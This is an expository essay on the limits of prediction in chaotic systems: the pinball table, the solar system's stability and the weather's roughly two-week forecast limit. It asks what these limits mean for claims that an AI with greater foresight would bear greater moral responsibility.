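# Limits to prediction in chaotic and social systems, and what they mean for AI foresight and responsibility

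## Predictability horizons and responsibility for what is foreseen

A predictability horizon is the lead time (the interval between a forecast and the event it concerns) beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average for outcomes of that sort. For rain, the horizon lies somewhere between a day and a year, because a forecast for tomorrow usually beats the seasonal average but a forecast for the same date next year does not. These horizons bear on moral philosophy because most accounts of responsibility make it depend in some way on what an agent could foresee.

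### Responsibility that grows with foresight

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually think a person is responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and were aware of the relevant things, including its likely consequences. Suppose John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. He is to blame if he knew what the button did and that Mary was there, but not if he mistook the button for a light switch through no fault of his own.

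For human beings this condition does a good deal of quiet work. Timpe (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's remark that no one would seriously maintain that we can be blamed for all the consequences of our acts, and one obvious reason is that we see so few of them in advance. An artificial agent might not have that excuse. The worry runs as follows:

1. An agent in control of its acts is answerable for the harms it foresees, because it foresees them and to the extent that it does. (Call this foresight-based responsibility.)
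2. An AI system may come to foresee far more of the consequences of its acts than any person can.
3. Its responsibility would then grow with its foresight, and nothing in step 1 puts a stop to the growth.

A hospital clerk who postpones a knee operation by a week expects the patient to have another week of pain, and is responsible for that at most. A scheduling system with enough foresight might also predict that the new date will make the patient miss a job interview, that the candidate who gets the job instead will move house, and that this candidate's child will be hurt on the new street. Any other date would have led to other harms. If the system is responsible for every harm it foresees, then it is responsible for nearly everything that follows from its timetable.

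Some writers on AI already lean towards parts of this view. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the more capable an AI agent is in a domain, the more we should expect from it there. *The Ethical Event Horizon* (2025) makes a bolder, conceptual proposal. It treats human ethical norms as simplifications that people need because their working memory is small, and suggests that these norms may not apply to a superintelligent system that understands cause and effect more deeply. Whether any system could have such a deep understanding is disputed.

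Step 1 also assumes more than it appears to. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes "foresight views", which hold that we are responsible only for the consequences we foresee. These views make foresight necessary for responsibility, but the worry requires foresight and control together to be sufficient. Someone can also be responsible for a harm without deserving blame for it, as John might be if he started the treadmill to throw Mary clear of a bullet. A defender of the scheduling system can likewise argue that it chose the least bad date and is not to blame. This is a fair point, but the choice would still need a great deal of justification.

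Many philosophers prefer to judge agents by what they could reasonably have foreseen rather than by what they actually foresaw, and the law does so in its own way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one analysis on which a consequence is foreseeable for an agent with the capacity and the opportunity to foresee it. Switching to this standard does not help much, because an AI system that could have computed a distant harm but did not would also be responsible for that harm.

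### The reply that foresight runs out

One reply is to accept step 1 but dispute step 2, on the grounds that foresight has limits however clever the forecaster, and so does any responsibility that depends on it. The opposing view goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past.

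*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the modern physics of chaos to answer Laplace. It argues that there are low limits on how well a superintelligence could predict some domains, even with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless. This sensitivity to initial conditions is the first of three limits the paper proposes. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they concede that the questions on which this depends are at least partly unsolved.

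A reflexive prediction changes the outcome it is about once people learn of it or act on it. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. Chaos theory in its usual form does not address this problem. *Predictability*, a long review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, assumes throughout that an external observer studies the system, in order to avoid the problem of self-prediction. That assumption does not hold for an AI system that gives advice or makes decisions, because the AI system is part of the world it forecasts.

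The remaining limit comes from other people's free choices. An employer's choice of candidate and a woman's choice of house both came between the new operation date and the child's injury. The reply treats two claims as one, though each needs its own proof. Only the first, that such choices are hard to predict, describes a limit on foresight. The second is that a free choice can shift responsibility to the person who makes it, even when someone else predicted it correctly.

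### Chaos and the horizon formula

A deterministic system is chaotic when its motion stays within bounds and yet two almost identical states move apart exponentially fast. Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 once a day and drops the whole-number part, so that the result always stays below 1. Starting from 0.300, the rule gives 0.600, then 0.200, 0.400 and 0.800. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. The gap doubles each day until, on the eighth day, the first sequence is at 0.800 and the second at 0.056. An error of one thousandth in measuring the starting point would by then make a forecast badly wrong, even though no step involves chance.

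The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states separate. An initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where e is roughly 2.72. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e. For errors that double daily, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per day, and the Lyapunov time is about 1.4 days. A system has as many exponents as variables, but the largest soon dominates the growth of almost any error, so Boffetta and colleagues follow common practice and call it "the" Lyapunov exponent.

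To find out how long a forecast stays usable, let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, and ask when the growing error reaches it. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

In the doubling example, if the tolerable error Δ is 0.25 and the initial error δ is 0.001, the ratio Δ/δ is 250 and T is about 8 days. If the measurement is 1,000 times more accurate, the initial error is one millionth and T is about 18 days. The thousandfold improvement adds ten days, and adding another ten would require a further thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

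The argument about AI depends on which of these quantities intelligence can alter. Better sensors and better inference from the same sensors both shrink δ, but usable forecast time grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. The exponent is a property of the system, so a forecaster who only observes cannot change it. The tolerance Δ depends on what the forecast is for. The predictability horizon lies where the error approaches the ordinary spread of the system's states and the forecast becomes no more informative than the long-run average.

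The formula, however, applies only to errors that are small and stay small, so the horizon of a real system should not be inferred from its Lyapunov exponent alone. *Predictability in the large* calls the formula a rough estimate and points to systems in which many processes run at different speeds, where T may have no relation to the largest exponent. For example, the gusts around a street corner become unpredictable within seconds, but the storm that drives them does not. The largest exponent describes the gusts, because it measures the fastest growth of the tiniest errors. When the initial error is not very small, as is common in practice, the leading exponent "may play no role at all", according to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*. That paper instead uses a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors grow at their actual size. The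 rule that better data extends the horizon only slowly therefore belongs to the simple case, and for any other system, researchers have to find out how errors grow through observation or simulation.

### What a horizon limits

We may fail to predict something today because our data are sparse or our model is crude. Better AI may well push back this practical limit. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead forecasts could reach with nearly perfect data and models, and only this limit can support a claim about all possible forecasters. Heninger and Johnson therefore separate uncertainty that more work could reduce from uncertainty that would remain, such as quantum uncertainty at the atomic scale.

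In the simple case, the formula gives the distance between the two. Suppose today's instruments locate things to within a metre, and the physical limit is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. The best possible forecaster could then measure ten billion times more precisely than we can. This would let it predict 33 days further ahead if errors double daily at every scale, and more than 3,000 years further if they double once a century. So depending on how fast errors grow, the same physical limit can leave an AI system almost no room to improve on people's forecasts, or more room than any practical question requires.

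Predicting what will happen differs from predicting what difference one's own act will make. Skill at most tasks depends on the second kind of prediction. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, notes in its wiki that a skilled agent needs to know what will happen contingent on what it chooses. A doctor may be nearly certain that a patient will die within the month and equally certain that no available treatment would change that. An engineer who leaves a bolt loose on a fairground ride can't predict how the season will go, but she knows she has made an accident more likely. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter made a similar point about planning, saying that a capable AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

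Harm usually depends on a comparison between outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a counterfactual definition, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not taken it, and a causal definition, on which the decision must be a cause of the harm. Under the counterfactual definition, a forecaster cannot tell from a perfect forecast of someone's misfortune alone whether the forecaster's own decision harmed her. That also requires a forecast of how she would have fared without the decision.

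Finally, a forecast may name one outcome, or it may be probabilistic and give the chances of several. In the doubling example, someone who knows the starting number to three decimals cannot say what the number will be on day 30, but she can say that it has an even chance of being above one half, both then and on day 3,000. Heninger and Johnson accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems the statistics remain predictable after individual outcomes no longer are, though they add that in other systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) are more dismissive in *The Paralysis Argument*, calling chaos theory "a red herring" in the debate over remote harms, partly because chaotic systems keep so much large-scale order.

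Of these distinctions, the one between outcomes and probabilities matters most for responsibility, because we blame people for causing harm even though they hardly ever know for certain that they will. A man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit cannot know whom he will hit, and will most likely hit nobody. If he does hit someone, he has been reckless, because he recognised the risk and took it. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the proposal that a possible harm counts against an act only when the agent could know that it will follow, because this "would permit reckless endangerment". They also reject a fixed threshold of probability. Suppose that pressing a button would bring you a small benefit but carry a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learned that the button put a million people at risk instead of one, you should clearly reconsider pressing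 it, even though the probability had not changed.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail the foresight must contain. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary would break her arm, or at least that she might. Others hold that he need only have believed that someone would or might be harmed. The more lenient view seems right for ordinary cases. A teacher who skips her preparation and then misinforms a pupil can be responsible without having foreseen the pupil's question. But this view needs a limit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether foreseeing something as general as "causing something bad" would be enough. If it would, the worry about AI returns, even if particular outcomes lie beyond the prediction horizon.

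The answer then depends largely on whether the agent must foresee an *increase* in the chance of harm. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman requires only a belief that the harm has some probability of occurring. On that condition chaos makes the worry worse, since almost any act has some chance of leading to almost any harm, and a system that could list more of the possibilities would be responsible for more. Most of the philosophers whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses on this point do require an increase, for the sensible reason that a risk that is the same whatever you do gives you no reason to take precautions. The reply might work if an increase is required, but only if the system can't tell whether moving the operation makes an injury to a child more likely, as well as being unable to tell which child will be hurt on which street.

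## Pinball and the planets

A pinball bouncing between bumpers becomes unpredictable in about a second. The planets' motion is also chaotic, but it stays predictable for tens of millions of years. Both horizons come from the formula T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), where λ is the rate at which errors grow, δ is the initial error and Δ is the largest acceptable error. Chaos rules out accurate prediction of a system's detailed motion beyond this horizon, but not within it.

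### Twelve bounces

In a companion piece to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R stand in an equilateral triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The ball travels at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and loses no energy when it bounces. The aim is to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

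Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. If b = 0, the ball hits the disk head-on and comes straight back. Otherwise it strikes a part of the surface tilted by an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Because the ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, its new path makes an angle of 2θ with its old one.

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It meets the disk where the tilt differs by dθ, and differentiating b = R sin θ gives db = R cos θ dθ. Since a cosine is never greater than 1, dθ is at least db/R. The two paths were parallel before the bounce, but afterwards they spread apart at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, so that

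new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error.

Heninger sets R at 2 cm and L at 5 cm, which makes the factor 5. After N bounces, the error has grown at least 5^N times, and 5¹² is about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer. With a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, and a tolerance of 2 cm, T is 11.9 bounces. This estimate is generous because a glancing blow at θ = 60° multiplies the error by 10 instead of 5, and because Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's initial velocity exactly.

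Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it by the fourth bounce. Placing it to within the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, would add fewer than nine bounces. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than we can, if it designed sharper cameras or more precise parts. By the same arithmetic, it would have to place the ball to within about 50 millionths of a millimetre.

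### The quantum floor

Precision cannot improve forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum, which is its mass times its velocity. Beyond some point, fixing the ball's starting position more precisely makes its velocity more uncertain, and the bounces amplify that uncertainty as well.

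Heninger places this floor at the width of an atom, which is too high for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the trade-off starts to matter only at about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of an atom's width. The uncertainty principle alone would therefore allow about 22 bounces. Twelve is still more realistic, because the atoms in the ball and the disks jitter with heat and no real disk is perfectly round at that scale. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because a floor ten million times lower adds only ten bounces.

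Solving the problem with quantum mechanics from the start does not help either. Physicists would describe the ball as a wave packet, a small region in which they might find it. The packet's centre follows the ordinary path, and its width grows at the rate already calculated. A packet that starts as wide as an atom is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces and extends across the whole table within another bounce or two. The equations then give only the chance of finding the ball in each place. Heninger thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not predict where it will turn up.

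The model leaves out friction, the slope of the board, and the powered bumpers that kick the ball away. Heninger argues that a real game must be even harder to predict. The bumpers probably do make it harder, but on a sloping board the ball usually rolls clear of the disks long before the twelfth bounce. More importantly, the model leaves out the flippers, and so everything the player does after the launch.

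### A ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson generalize from examples like this one to two reasons why a superintelligence might be hardly better than people at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it may have what they call a "low ceiling", being too hard for anyone to do well, however intelligent. The superintelligence they have in mind is limited only by the laws of physics, so a ceiling that holds for it must also hold for any AI system that people could build.

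I can see no way around the argument that there is a low limit on how well anyone can predict the path of an undisturbed ball. But Heninger also claims that if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. The calculation doesn't support this, because it assumes nobody touches the ball after the launch. A player who could correct the ball's path after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead, and real experts do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

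Twelve bounces is also a short horizon only because a pinball bounces many times a second.

### Errors among the planets

Laplace, who imagined the all-knowing intelligence, also helped give the planets their reputation for regularity. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) recounts that he was the first to show that the planets' pull on one another does not make their average distances from the Sun drift steadily. His calculation was approximate, but most astronomers believed the solar system was stable until the late twentieth century.

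In 1989 Laskar found that the solar system was chaotic. Computers were then too slow to follow every planet round the Sun for millions of years, so he averaged out the yearly motion and kept only the slow changes in the orbits. The resulting equations had more than 150,000 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years and cover 200 million years in a few hours. The inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) had a Lyapunov time of about five million years.

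By Laskar's figures, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. These figures assume that the error grows tenfold every 10 million years, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. If the Lyapunov time were exactly 5 million years, the error after 100 million years would be only about 7 million kilometres, but it would reach 150 million kilometres 15 million years later. The prediction horizon is therefore much less sensitive to the exact Lyapunov time than the error on any given date is.

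Later estimates of the Lyapunov time are close to Laskar's. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) gives a distribution around five million years, and *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) cites values of five to seven million years from numerical experiments.

According to the formula, locating the Earth to within a millimetre instead of 15 metres would extend the forecast by about 42 million years, but asteroids prevent this. *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta* (2011) calculates that these two large asteroids have Lyapunov times of only about 29,000 and 14,000 years, because they and their neighbours keep passing close to one another. Even with very precise measurements of their positions from space missions, nobody could predict their motion beyond about 400,000 years. They also pull on the planets, so their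 unpredictability adds errors to forecasts of the planets' orbits, however accurately we know the planets' current positions.

The paper tested this by running pairs of simulations with almost identical starting positions and comparing the Earth's eccentricity, a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle. The paired simulations agreed for nearly 70 million years without the asteroids' pull and for about 60 million with it. The paper calls the shorter figure an absolute limitation. This limit also applies to the past, which matters to geologists who date rocks by changes in the Earth's orbit. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) finds that passing stars, which might have shortened the horizon further, make no difference over the past 56 million years.

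### The odds that Mercury's orbit fails

Beyond that horizon a single simulation shows only one of many possible futures, so astronomers run many and count the results. In 2009 Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, roughly the time until the Sun becomes a red giant. Each began from slightly different positions, all compatible with what we know of the solar system today. In about 1% of the runs Mercury's orbit became very elongated, and in many of these Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun. In one run the disturbance spread to Mars and destabilized the orbits of all the inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau repeated that run with 201 small variations, and in 48 of them another planet struck the Earth.

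The percentage is uncertain because so few runs were unstable. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021) calculates it from the 2009 simulations as 0.80% ± 0.18%. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) used averaged equations like Laskar's to run 10,560 simulations and found 42 collisions, or about 0.4%.

The best check comes from Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*. They ran two new sets of 2,750 simulations and combined them with two older sets, for a total of 9,601. The probability of instability was about 0.1% over the next three billion years and about 1% over the next five. The four sets used different numerical methods and did not all include the same minor effects, such as the pull of Pluto, but their results agreed within statistical error.

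The forecast still depends on getting the major physical effects right. When Laskar used Newton's laws without general relativity, the probability of a collision rose from about 1% to 60%. Relativity slightly speeds up the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, which keeps it out of step with the rotation of Jupiter's orbit. When the two fall into step, Jupiter can stretch Mercury's orbit. Counting outcomes across many simulations accounts for uncertainty about the starting positions, but it cannot correct for a missing law of physics, because every simulation would share the error.

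The most important revision so far accounts for stars that pass close to the Sun, which the earlier simulations omitted. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) estimated a 5% chance of a very powerful encounter in the next five billion years, then simulated 2,000 solar systems that had one. About 11% of these lost at least one planet. Multiplying the two figures gives an extra risk of about 0.56%, which raises the total from the 0.8 to 1% caused by the planets' own chaos to roughly 1.4 to 1.6%. Pluto, which earlier studies had considered completely safe over this period, has about a 4% chance of being lost. The Earth has about a 0.2% chance of colliding with another planet or leaving the solar system.

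Kaib and Raymond's direct test was less conclusive. Five of 1,000 simulations with a realistic mixture of passing stars lost a planet, compared with one of 1,000 in which the stars were too light to matter. Both rates are below the 1% that earlier work predicts from the planets alone, and Kaib and Raymond suggest that bad luck and their numerical method may explain this. I trust the larger estimate more, but it is a recent result from one team. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) still gives the older figure of about 1% for Mercury.

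### Horizons in a system's own time

Measured in Lyapunov times, the two prediction horizons are similar. The pinball's twelve bounces take about 19 Lyapunov times, and the planets' 100 million years are about 23 at Laskar's rate of error growth. In ordinary time they are very different, because a ball moving at a metre per second crosses twelve 5 cm gaps in 0.6 seconds. The solar system's chaos develops too slowly to excuse an engineer whose satellite falls on a town. Knowing that a system is chaotic therefore tells us little about whether it becomes unpredictable soon enough to excuse a failure of foresight.

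A system can remain stable long after we lose the ability to predict its exact state. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* cites estimates that Mercury's orbit would reach an even chance of becoming unstable only after 30 to 40 billion years, thousands of times its Lyapunov time. In all 1,600 simulations in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015), the Earth's orbit stayed stable for five billion years. We cannot predict where on its orbit the Earth will be in 200 million years, but we can be fairly confident that the orbit itself will be much the same.

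More computing power helps with this second kind of forecast. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) describes a way to simulate different stretches of the solar system's future in parallel. Individual paths no longer match after about 100 million years, so the paper measures accuracy over a billion years by comparing sets of runs. Faster methods like this let astronomers run more simulations and estimate the odds more precisely. The pinball also has stable odds. Nobody can say whether a particular ball will still be between the disks after 20 bounces, but a simulation could estimate what share of launches last that long.

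These odds bear on whether an agent must foresee an increase in the chance of harm. In one of Abbot and colleagues' sets, the simulations differed only in Mercury's starting position, typically by about a centimetre. Moving Mercury by a centimetre today could decide whether it eventually hits Venus, but no forecaster could tell which way to move it to prevent a collision, and the chance of one would be about 1% either way. By contrast, a close encounter with a star raises the chance of losing a planet to about 11%, and a forecaster could know this without knowing which planet would be lost, or when.

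## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Measuring a pinball or a planet more precisely usually extends how far ahead we can predict its motion, even if only by a few bounces or a few million years. With the weather, the gain from more precise measurements may shrink to nothing. Most meteorologists think nobody will ever predict the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead, however good their instruments and computers become. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, and one team has used such a model to argue that the limit is about twice as long.

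### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to work in 1966 by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and meteorologists extrapolated the limit from this growth. People often credit the limit instead to Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who did most to found modern chaos theory.

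An estimate of this kind does not set a fixed limit. It relies on the same steady exponential growth as the formula T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), so halving the initial error would add five days to the forecast, and halving it again would add five more. The five-day figure was also optimistic. Errors of the size found in today's forecasts double in about a day, according to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

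Theory guarantees that forecasts of the atmosphere eventually fail, but, as Lorenz (1975) noted, it does not establish how quickly. Researchers have to estimate the rate by running a model from two or more slightly different starting states and measuring how fast the results diverge. Most of the estimates that Lorenz (1982) discusses came from such experiments.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. He proposed that some fluids obey deterministic laws, yet no observer can distinguish them from systems that run on chance. In such a fluid, two states that differ by a tiny observational error become as different as two states picked at random within a fixed time, which reducing the error cannot lengthen. Many meteorologists now reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim, since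 under ordinary chaos forecasts could be extended without limit if the data kept improving.

### Why smaller errors can stop helping

The atmosphere contains swirling motions, or eddies, of every size from a gust at a street corner to a storm system thousands of kilometres wide. If forecasters know everything about the eddies wider than a kilometre and nothing about the smaller ones, their forecast will fail first for eddies a kilometre wide, then for those two kilometres wide, then four, and so on up to the storm system. How far ahead they can forecast depends on how long each doubling takes.

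In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size L. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, and is therefore proportional to L^(2/3). Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. Now assume that an error passes from one size of eddy to eddies twice as large in about one turnover of the larger eddy. If the last step, into the largest eddies, takes a time T₀, the step before it takes 2^(−2/3) × T₀, or 0.63 T₀. The one before that takes 0.40 T₀. Adding up all the steps, from infinitely small eddies to the largest, gives

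T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀.

There are infinitely many steps, but the early ones are so quick that the total time is finite. If the last step takes five days, an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies takes 13.5 days to reach the largest ones. Observers who could track every eddy down to a thousandth of the size of the largest could already forecast to within about three hours of that limit. Perfect measurements of the still smaller eddies would add only those three hours.

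The sum converges only because the steps get shorter as the eddies get smaller. If every step took the same time T₀, each halving of the smallest observable eddy would add T₀ to the forecast's range, which could in principle be extended indefinitely. Whether the steps get shorter depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how a fluid's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a larger k means smaller eddies. If the energy at k is proportional to k^(−n), the turnover time of an eddy of size L is proportional to L^((3−n)/2). Ordinary turbulence has n = 5/3, which gives the power of 2/3 used above. At n = 3 the turnover time is the same for eddies of every size, so the sum grows without limit.

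The real atmosphere contains both regimes. As Selz and Craig describe, its observed spectrum has n close to 3 for large weather systems and close to 5/3 below roughly 400 km. Let T be the time an error needs to spread from eddies 200 km wide to eddies 400 km wide. By the sum above, an error that starts at a vanishingly small scale reaches 400 km in 2.7T. Four more doublings, at T each, bring it to 6,400 km, for a total of 6.7T. The limit is therefore finite, and it is two weeks if T is about two days. By this rough estimate, an error spends more than half of the two weeks among the large weather systems, where better observations still help in the usual way.

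Theorists accept the general idea more readily than Lorenz's own equations. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) explains the main objection, which is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a 5/3 spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder applied his method to two kinds of flow whose equations and spectra do match. The two-dimensional flow (n = 3) was predictable without limit, but the other (n = 5/3) was not. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable. Lorenz's 1969 model also left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms outside the tropics, a criticism he later accepted. His argument shows how a finite limit could arise, but finding where it lies takes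 a realistic simulation.

### Measuring the limit in a simulation

The best-known attempt to estimate the limit is by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They used the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with 9 km grid cells, and a new American model with 3 km cells. In the American model they ran identical-twin experiments, which compare runs started from almost the same state. According to a summary by Penn State, where Zhang worked, midlatitude forecasts were reliable nine to ten days ahead, new technology might add four or five days over the coming decades, and the ultimate limit was about two weeks.

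Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, write that cutting the initial error to a tenth of its current size could extend forecasts by at most five days, assuming a nearly perfect model.

To test the effect of reducing the initial error further, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, with errors ranging from 100% down to 0.1% of today's. If errors always doubled daily, each tenfold reduction would add about 3.3 days to the forecast. In ICON, the forecast lengthened steadily until the initial error was down to about 10% of its present size. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, so each further reduction added less time, and the forecast levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as no longer useful once the errors reached a quarter of their maximum energy, so a higher threshold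 would give a somewhat later limit.

A tiny difference between two simulations first grows quickly in showers and thunderstorms, where rising moist air releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds are in completely different places. Gravity waves (ripples in the air's density) and air flowing out of the cloud tops spread the difference outward. It then grows along with ordinary weather systems until, after about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns on the planet differ between the two simulations.

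Two weeks is a round figure for a range of results, and other simulations have given somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite twin experiments in which errors stopped growing only after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

All of these measurements come from simulated atmospheres. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned Zhang and colleagues' methods partly because models are imperfect. Sun and colleagues answered that model error is irrelevant to the intrinsic limit. That is fair as a point of definition, since the intrinsic limit assumes a nearly perfect model. But the experiments apply to the real atmosphere only if real thunderstorms amplify errors as simulated ones do, and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere to check.

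The smallest eddies may also affect today's forecasts less than the butterfly image suggests. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that regional forecasts may often fail because of large-scale errors. Such errors set only a practical limit on prediction.

### A month of weather, fitted in hindsight

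Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A neural network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts six hours ahead at each step.

Vonich and Hakim used a small version of GraphCast to look for the best possible starting state. They began with ERA5's description of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter the forecast's error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this up to 100 times. They then lengthened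 the forecast three days at a time, adjusting the starting state again at each step, until the fit covered two weeks.

They did this for 732 starting times, at midnight and noon Greenwich time on every day of 2020. At ten days, the fitted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the unaltered ERA5 states, which corresponds to a cut of about 63% in the typical size of the error. The reductions in squared error ranged from 77% to 91%.

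For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. They scored these forecasts by how well the predicted pattern of high and low pressure in the middle atmosphere matched the real one, after subtracting the normal pattern for the time of year from both. A perfect match scores 1, and forecasters conventionally treat 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast. The average score stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant up to day 33.

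Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state for 1 March required knowing the weather until the beginning of April. Vonich and Hakim claim that there are starting states from which GraphCast tracks the real weather for about a month, but they say they cannot identify those states in real time.

Two of their results show how hard that would be. First, they averaged all 732 corrections and added the average to each ERA5 state, which is the sort of adjustment a forecaster could make in advance, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Second, the individual corrections changed quickly from one starting time to the next. Much of the resemblance was gone after about a day, so yesterday's correction would be a poor guide to today's.

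GraphCast is also chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from nearly identical states, the differences between the runs doubled daily from about the third day. At that rate they would double 24 times by day 27, growing about 17 million times larger. To stay on the fitted path for that long, a forecaster would need a starting error about 17 million times smaller than the error she could tolerate at the end. If she could tolerate an error of 10 °C, she would need to know the initial temperatures to better than a millionth of a degree.

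The existence of starting states that let GraphCast follow the weather for a month is compatible in principle with Lorenz's two-week limit. A perfect deterministic model with an exact starting state could follow the weather indefinitely, even if the slightest error would ruin the forecast within two weeks. But it is surprising that such states exist for GraphCast, which works with cells about 100 km wide and does not represent individual thunderstorms. If thunderstorms constantly changed the course of large-scale weather, no starting state should let such a model follow it for a month. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

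A less exciting possibility is that the fitting procedure found odd inputs that push GraphCast towards the known answer without describing the atmosphere any better. Researchers can similarly make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing a few pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person.

Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks try to maximize a network's error, whereas their method minimizes it. This reply is weak because an attacker can also steer a network towards a chosen output, which is also a minimization. Their other answers are better. Ten times as many rounds of fitting barely improved the results, and the procedure reached a similar minimum error in every case. The average correction also looked physically sensible. It strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that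 part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. Twelve repetitions with a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar results.

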